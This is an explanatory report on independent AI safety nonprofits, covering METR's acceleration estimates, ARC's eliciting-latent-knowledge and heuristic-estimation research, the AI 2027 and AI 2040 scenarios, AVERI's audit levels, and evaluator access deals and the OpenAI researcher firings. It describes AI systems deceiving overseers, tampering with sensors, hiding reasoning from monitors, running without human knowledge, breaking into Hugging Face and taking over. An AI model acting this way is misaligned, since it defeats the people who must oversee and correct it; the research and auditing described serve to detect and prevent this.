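METR gave several reasons why the doubling might be an overestimate, including that the index it relied on consists of tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The doubling could also be an underestimate if AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI soon published its own study, which found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The two companies may differ, or the measure may be too noisy to tell.

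The Anthropic report shows how access to unreleased models can affect the result. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's index gave 1.9, largely because it included those models. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that the acceleration is visible only when they are included.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's current scaling policy. She thought the company had already crossed a threshold that the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", though she did not present this as METR's official finding. METR can point this out, but it can't make Anthropic act on it.

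Readers have to take much of the report on trust. Anthropic could remove confidential material, and METR says the removals included most of the evidence it found most useful. Cotra herself said the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

### Do capability measures feed the race?

METR may help to speed up AI progress by showing investors how fast it is happening. Its founders left or stayed out of the AI companies, but their work has become part of the competition between them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores" and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve on METR's chart rising. It also repeats a joke, which it describes as only a slight exaggeration, that the chart is holding up the stock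 market.

Christiano answered this objection in a forum post in July 2023, while ARC Evals was still part of ARC. He accepted that information about what AI agents can do might attract investment, but thought that sharing it reduced the risk on balance because people prepare better for dangers they can see. He also thought it safer to discover what existing models could do while they were still fairly weak than to leave abilities unexplored until someone suddenly unlocked them in a stronger model.

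This is a reasonable argument, though it depends on governments and companies using the warning. METR limits the harm a little by publishing a model's horizon only once the model is public, so the chart doesn't reveal a company's unreleased progress to its rivals. The companies also have plenty of their own tests, and investors would probably have noticed ChatGPT's revenue anyway. Nobody can measure how much money the chart attracted, but it probably added less to the race than a new company training frontier models would have.

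The conflict is stronger for evidence from inside a company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November report, saying the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their AI research. If he is right, METR could not have published all the evidence that persuaded it without adding to the acceleration it was measuring. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and only people who have seen the redacted material can tell how much of it was withheld for safety.

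## What the forecasters, auditors and theorists produced

METR's main work requires access to AI companies' models. Most of the other nonprofits founded by people who left labs chose work that needs much less access. ARC went back to mathematics after its evaluators left, the AI Futures Project writes scenarios, and AVERI works out how audits should run. None of them has a chart like METR's, so this section compares their results with what they set out to do.

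### The diamond and the camera

ARC published its first report in December 2021, eight months after Christiano announced the organization. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor within the system uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. The system searches through many plans and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

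Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks normal. Yet the predictor must contain some trace of the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. The problem is how to get that information out.

An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on easy cases, where they know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues showed how this could fail, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

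- A direct translator looks up what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

They disagree only when the footage misleads people, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer to train on. If the people labelling the easy cases sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

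ARC worked on this as a game in which a "builder" proposed a training method and a "breaker" looked for any plausible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. One counterexample, even an unlikely one, was enough to reject a method, because ARC wanted methods that work in the worst case. The report describes a series of proposals, all of which ARC rejected. Christiano and colleagues were still optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or an understanding of why the problem was hard.

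ARC has not published a solution, but the report gave other researchers a clear problem to work on. EleutherAI, a research group that had no part in writing the report, describes its project on the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

### Heuristic arguments

By late 2022 ARC was working on a more basic problem, how to make heuristic arguments precise enough to apply to neural networks. A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate that may turn out to be wrong. Mathematicians often make such estimates about prime numbers by assuming that two facts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC's researchers described their aim in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), and hoped this approach would be easier than interpretability or a formal proof of how a network behaves.

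One of the two uses they had in mind was to explain why a model makes its predictions. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as separating cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. If researchers could explain why the model normally predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, they could raise an alarm whenever it made that prediction for a different reason.

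The other use was to estimate the chance of rare disasters. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a model and a second network that checks it, outputting 1 if the model does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The checker's average output is the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is one in a billion, testers would need about a billion random inputs to see a single case, so ARC wants to estimate it from the networks' internal workings instead.

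This second line of work has become ARC's main focus. A visitor to ARC, who described the trip in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), had found the diamond problem sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models. By then ARC had organized its research around a "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that whenever researchers can estimate something about a network by running it on random inputs, a method that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

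Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from number theory in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Suppose you want to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. You check 1,000 of them and find 530 even and 470 odd. Sampling gives an estimate of 53%, because it assumes the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. The structural method presumes that the two outcomes are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The surplus of even cases in the sample therefore doesn't change its estimate for the unchecked numbers, and its overall estimate moves only from 50% to about 50.000003%, which is far closer to the truth.

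The difference matters for neural networks because a deceptive model may behave well on every input the testers try. A method that doesn't assume untested inputs resemble tested ones is harder to fool this way.

### What ARC has proved

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the principle its best support so far. Christiano is one of the paper's senior authors. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the simplest standard kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, then applies a simple function to each resulting number. The task was to estimate a network's average output over random inputs, given its weights.

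Let *n* be the width of the network, meaning the number of units in each layer, and ε² the average squared error one is willing to accept. Running the network once takes about *n*² operations, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, so the costs are

sampling: *n*²/ε²  ARC's method: *n*/ε²

ARC's method therefore needs less computation by a factor of *n*, ignoring constants. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with random weights and polynomial functions between the layers, provided ε² is no larger than about 1/*n*².

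The method describes the spread of values at each layer by its cumulants, instead of running inputs through the network. Cumulants are a series of statistics that starts with the averages and the covariances (how pairs of units vary together). Later terms measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes these statistics until it reaches the output. Tracking only the averages and covariances takes about *n*³ operations, as many as running *n* samples, but gives a squared error of about 1/*n*² instead of 1/*n*. At a width of 256, that is 1/65,536 instead of 1/256, again ignoring constants.

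In experiments on networks of that width with four hidden layers, ARC's algorithms beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer, the result most relevant to catastrophic failures.

These networks are still very far from anything a lab would release, because their weights are random and they have learned nothing. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with ARC to improve the estimates, says the methods break down as networks get deeper and calls extending them to trained networks "remarkably hard". ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for work on random networks.

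### The rest of ARC's plan, and whether labs have adopted it

Winer describes how ARC hopes to move from random networks to real ones. Researchers would watch a model during training, record new structure as it forms, and use the record to better estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. They would then train the model to lower that estimate. They want to watch training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing except what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting them after training would be hopeless.

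Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it, and that it has thought little about real-world data or what behaviour to train for. The anomaly detector for the diamond problem is mostly "on the back burner", and nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

Christiano left ARC for a time to work in government and returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely right, is that everything a neural network does has an explanation that people could in principle find. The second, which he thinks is less than 50% likely to be right, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that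 if it is going to fail, there's a good chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

Christiano defends these odds by arguing that a backup is needed. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and that without a backup, delays would then buy only months or years to invent something else. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. But in the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, and a takeover might still happen because developers applied them badly. He told a commenter that this was one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

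Outsiders have little evidence for judging the second bet. One researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that ARC progressed faster in 2025 than at any time since 2022, though that researcher has been involved since then. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a series of posts on the difficulties, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One reply pointed out that similar objections would once have seemed to show that ordinary training could never teach a network general facts about the world. That is a reason not to give up early, but training did eventually work, and ARC's search for explanations has not yet worked on any trained network of interest.

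In 2021 Christiano wanted an algorithm that labs could adopt immediately, but five years later ARC has none to offer. The idea of his that labs did adopt in those years was the responsible scaling policy, which grew out of ARC's evaluation work. Very few people have worked on ARC's theory. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside survey of safety research, puts the whole line of work at between one and ten full-time researchers.

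### How the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. They wrote forward from the present one period at a time, then threw the draft away and started again. They extrapolated trends in computing power and AI abilities, consulted experts, and ran war games in which people played governments, companies and AI systems. Separate papers explained the forecasts for computing power, timing, security, the speed of later progress and the goals AI systems might develop.

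The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever US lab is in the lead. OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research, at first by 50%. In early 2027 China steals one of the models, and in March OpenBrain has a model that writes software better than the best human programmers. By the autumn a later model is making a year's worth of progress every week, and researchers find signs that it has been deceiving them. Someone leaks the evidence to the press.

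The scenario then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain and the government keep going because China is close behind, and by 2030 the AI systems have killed nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and build models they can understand, but a small committee ends up controlling the most powerful technology in history. The AI Futures Project later summarized its prediction as extinction or an "irreversible concentration of power".

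### Grading *AI 2027*

In early 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that, on the things it could measure, AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It later raised this estimate to about 75%. The superhuman programmer that the scenario expected in March 2027 would arrive around March 2028 at the lower pace and November 2027 at the higher one. These dates assume a steady pace, but the scenario's main claim is that progress will speed up sharply once AI does the research.

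The authors graded their own predictions, but they published a figure showing that they had predicted faster progress than occurred. Sympathetic readers focus on the correct predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the scenario, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts have moved both earlier and later, and they refer to different events. From 2022 until early 2025 his median for AGI, the year by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived, was 2027. It had moved to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out. *AI 2027* used the single year its authors thought most likely, not the midpoint of their forecasts. In November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In spring 2026 he moved his forecast for an automated coder, an AI able to replace a lab's whole programming staff, from late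 2029 to about the middle of 2028. He expects an automated coder to come before AGI, so comparing that date with the earlier "2030" would exaggerate his change of mind.

He expects superintelligence to come later still. In July 2026 he said it was probably only a few years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

### Criticism of the forecasts

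The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a blogger called titotal, who examined the computer model behind the timing forecast. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the doublings together take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. That date doesn't depend on the starting point, so a model that can now do one-minute tasks would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one that can do one-hour tasks. Titotal argued that the data didn't justify such a curve and that the curve's shape largely determined the forecast.

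Lifland accepted several of the points and revised the model. But he defended the idea that horizon growth should speed up, arguing that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour ones. The AI Futures Project has since built a new forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, and lists Lifland and Brendan Halstead as its lead authors. Titotal's objection still applies in a weaker form to any forecast of this kind, because nobody has data on how fast horizons grow when tasks take people years.

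The scenario format can also mislead readers, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true but tends to make it more convincing. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) argues for detail on the grounds that abstract plans can hide contradictions that appear only when someone works through the plan step by step. This is a good reason to write scenarios as a way to test ideas, but it doesn't help readers who take the story as a prediction, as the title *AI 2027* encourages them to do.

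### Who read it

About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that millions have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. Vance said in 2025 that he had read it and that it seriously worried him, according to tportal's Croatian news report *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. There's no public evidence that the scenario changed a particular decision, but Kokotajlo seems to be aiming at a later moment. According to tportal, he told the Washington Post that a US president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes ideas like his will already be part of the debate by then.

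### *AI 2040*

The second scenario came out on 9 July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation and not a prediction, and its subtitle, *Plan A*, is meant to make that clear. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not acted. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the timetable:

- In 2029 the two governments agree to stop developing new models while everyone keeps using the existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a body that oversees AI development.
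- From 2030 to 2035 countries put AI to wider use but hold its abilities at the level of top human experts. By 2035 AI and robots do about 85% of all work and the economy doubles every year. Each American receives a dividend of around $1 million a year.
- From 2035 to 2039 the limit stays in place while researchers learn to train honest AI systems and to check that they have succeeded.
- From 2040 governments relax the limit and allow superintelligence.

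All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the great powers accept what the authors call "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI computing power. The authors put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10–30%, according to ITmedia.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Semafor also asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message about AI and prosperity might be a better sales pitch. He said the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and he hoped savvier people would make the plan more appealing. The fairy-tale objection is serious because the plan depends on two rivals reaching an agreement. Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan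 by the time he discussed it on Lawfare's podcast.

The plan also depends on each side being able to check that the other keeps its promises. Auditors are only beginning to work out how to do that.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

When Brundage left OpenAI, he was already interested in how companies could prove that their systems were safe without giving away secrets. In January 2026 he and 47 co-authors published a long paper on this question, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which aimed to stop companies from "checking their own homework". The co-authors include three people from METR, and Steven Adler and Cullen O'Keefe, who both left OpenAI. Being listed as an author does not mean endorsing everything in the paper.

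Its main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. In the table, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can miss | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Now |
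| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing power; safety cases; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about all models, including training data; decisions as managers make them; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
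| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Completely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its rules for releasing the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today but say it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the US and China. *AI 2040* relies on roughly that kind of checking.

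The paper argues that auditors should examine whole companies instead of single models. An auditor might find that a company's main product is safe and miss a more dangerous model that staff use internally. The company may change settings after the audit, for example by giving a model a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an audit of the released product alone could easily have missed the danger.

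METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic was close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it measured the speed of research and did not check Anthropic's safety claims as an auditor would.

### The accounting model and AEF-1

Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They think it could attract better staff by paying more than the government does. AVERI has none of these powers but plans to do a little of the same work through "soft pressure".

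AVERI's staff also helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations that AVERI helped found. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside tests. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more ambitious one that would settle practical questions, such as when a company should let auditors see information about training and whether auditors should work on company laptops.

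Pilot audits are still small. AVERI's secure-enclave test for Google involved one of the company's lighter models. Brundage and colleagues note that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar method, also on small systems that were not in commercial use. AVERI's Sean McGregor has released BenchRisk, which scores the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it to score a company's private tests and report the scores without publishing the tests.

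AVERI has defined what an audit should be and tried out some of the tools, but no one has yet published an AAL-2 audit of any leading company's safety claims.

### Sampura's judge

Sampura Research, the newest of the nonprofits, had no results by autumn 2026. Jain and Jacob want to build a "judge" whose AI part might, for example, ask a person for help when it is unsure. They plan to publish a leaderboard comparing their system with human reviewers and with judges built only from models such as GPT or Gemini, according to NDTV Profit. They also want to make a product for ordinary people to report an AI agent that is going off course.

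Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doubts that general benchmarks are the right approach. She points out that regulators approve a drug for a particular illness and dose, and wants similarly specific tests for AI. Jain and Jacob accept that AI alone may be the best judge. Jain's 2024 finding that adding people helped only modestly supports that possibility.

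### What a lab could have published

A lab could have published nearly all of ARC's theory, since the proofs contain no trade secrets or accusations. But ARC lets its researchers spend years on work that Christiano himself gives a one in ten chance of fully succeeding, and few companies would pay for that when they have models to release.

The case for auditing came partly from inside a lab. Brundage was at OpenAI in 2020 when he and many co-authors proposed third-party audits in an earlier paper. But a lab can't independently audit itself, and its rivals would not let it audit them. A standard for auditors would also carry less weight if the audited companies alone had written it.

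Larsen's list of other proposals for the future includes one from OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei, though he thinks none is worked out in as much detail as *AI 2040*. But it is hard to imagine a lab publishing a story in which the leading US developer loses control of its own models, or a plan that would make all of its research public. *AI 2040* would also have companies give the public access to advanced models now used only for internal testing. Kokotajlo told the Washington Post that he expected the companies to dislike this.

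## How independent the outsiders are

Barnes and Brundage left OpenAI partly to speak without a company's approval, but how much freedom the nonprofit founders gained depends on the work they chose. ARC can prove theorems and the AI Futures Project can write scenarios without a lab's permission, but METR and AVERI need access from labs, which can attach conditions. Outsiders can also lose independence through their funders, or through staff and board members with ties to the companies.

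### Access up to the summer of 2026

In its early years, METR had no formal right of access to AI companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR described its early tests for OpenAI and Anthropic as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". The companies gave it some non-public access and free computing credits but made no commitments about future access. METR worked under confidentiality agreements and worried that people would take it for an official watchdog that would speak up if it saw something alarming. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, claimed that METR seemed to have had no special access after the first half of 2023.

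Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators often still had limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but they pointed out that it doesn't define the word.

METR got better terms that spring, when Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) published a review that also covered what Anthropic had removed from the public version. In a review like this, though, the company assembles the evidence that METR criticizes.

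Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They also gave METR non-public information, including how they used those models themselves. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, adds that METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, but did not control the text. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. The approval process evidently did not stop METR from publishing this conclusion, which no company would have chosen to advertise.

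In the summer OpenAI let in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In one exercise, a three-week trial of embedded evaluation, two researchers attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

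The other exercise was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the researchers first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

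That admission is some of the best evidence about METR's independence. No contract obliged the researchers to consider whether labs would invite them back. They did so because they need continued access to labs, and formal publication rights would not remove that pressure. They deserve credit for telling readers about it.

### The September pledges and the terms that followed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* describes the access Altman promised as similar to that of OpenAI's own employees. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

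In private, the companies asked for more control than that. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Under the second measure, a small evaluator would need a separate team for each lab.

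Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not cover all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but here the confidential information may be evidence that a model is dangerous.

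In a public letter, evaluators asked, at minimum, for control of their own findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, which sort outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and freedom after its current review. An evaluator hoping to move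 up has a reason to be agreeable in the meantime, though Anthropic may well need time to learn whether it can trust a new evaluator.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI decides what to share according to what each evaluation needs. The table lists the terms of five arrangements from 2026.

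| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | Limits on access | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, four companies, spring | Internal models, including their written reasoning; some non-public information | Terms varied with what each company shared | Companies approved the non-public evidence but not the text | backlist |
| OpenAI's trial with METR and Redwood, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Escorts on site; devices that stayed on the premises | A summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose its redactions | The Straits Times |
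| Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood, August | Transcripts of the agents' work | Six days in all; OpenAI's intellectual property excluded | OpenAI redacted non-public information | The Indian Express |
| Anthropic and METR, announced October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, for six METR employees | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | CNA |
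| OpenAI and Apollo, from November | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for a team of six over four months | Access depends on the assessment | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |

The evaluators' position improved within a few months. In August METR could not tell readers that OpenAI had redacted something, but by October it could publicly question Anthropic's redactions. The new terms did not settle how much the labs would redact, and the amount was still a problem in METR's November report on Anthropic.

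Anthropic's ban on sharing model architecture, meaning a model's basic design, is a significant limit on outside evaluators. They rely on a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, but some new designs let a model do more of its reasoning internally without writing it down. METR can test whether a model's written reasoning is still informative. If it isn't, METR can't examine the design to see why, and it can't check the next model's design to see whether the problem is about to get worse. But a company that showed evaluators its architecture would be giving away a valuable secret, so both sides have a reasonable case.

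### The OpenAI firings

The design of OpenAI's models also led to the firing of three safety researchers. Most early reports of the firings relied on the *Wall Street Journal*, where Keach Hagey, Maxwell Zeff and Berber Jin reported on 1 October 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) took the story from the *Journal*. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, relied on the *Journal* for the names, but AFP also got a statement from OpenAI that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

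The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The same reporters later published a longer account, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which gives the following sequence:

- In the summer Balesni and others proposed that AI companies agree not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the subject.
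- METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had put Korbak on its team for working with METR, and he talked to Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
- On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began an investigation into the leak.
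- Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI fired all three.

Two of the three linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to mean that it suspected him of leaking. Wang,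 by contrast, said in her statement that OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive email by mistake, and had reported it immediately.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. They said the three had violated clear policies, the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for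 the firings and Wang's access to the email was not in itself the problem. OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, because it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those people had not seen the evidence either. In OpenAI's favour, the three had criticized it publicly for weeks before the investigation. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI's silence about the details counts against it, because the researchers can't rebut an accusation they haven't heard.

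On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to treat their dismissal as a "pretext for stepping away from those partnerships", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR five weeks later, so that fear has not come true.

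They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which is harder to check. Korbak told the *Journal* that staff were afraid to talk to third parties and that companies needed clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. This matters to evaluators because employees know which tests failed and which documents to ask for. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to attest. These terms protect readers from rumors, but they also make employees' evidence partly dependent on the company's cooperation, and employees who are nervous may not speak at all.

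### Payment, donations and free model use

Evaluators have more control over who funds them than over what access labs give them. METR takes no money from AI companies or frontier lab employees. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI rules, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Brundage wrote in his launch post that no single donor provides most of AVERI's funding. When asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid for the pilot audit of its Gemini model, he replied that AVERI had taken no compensation, according to MINT Research.

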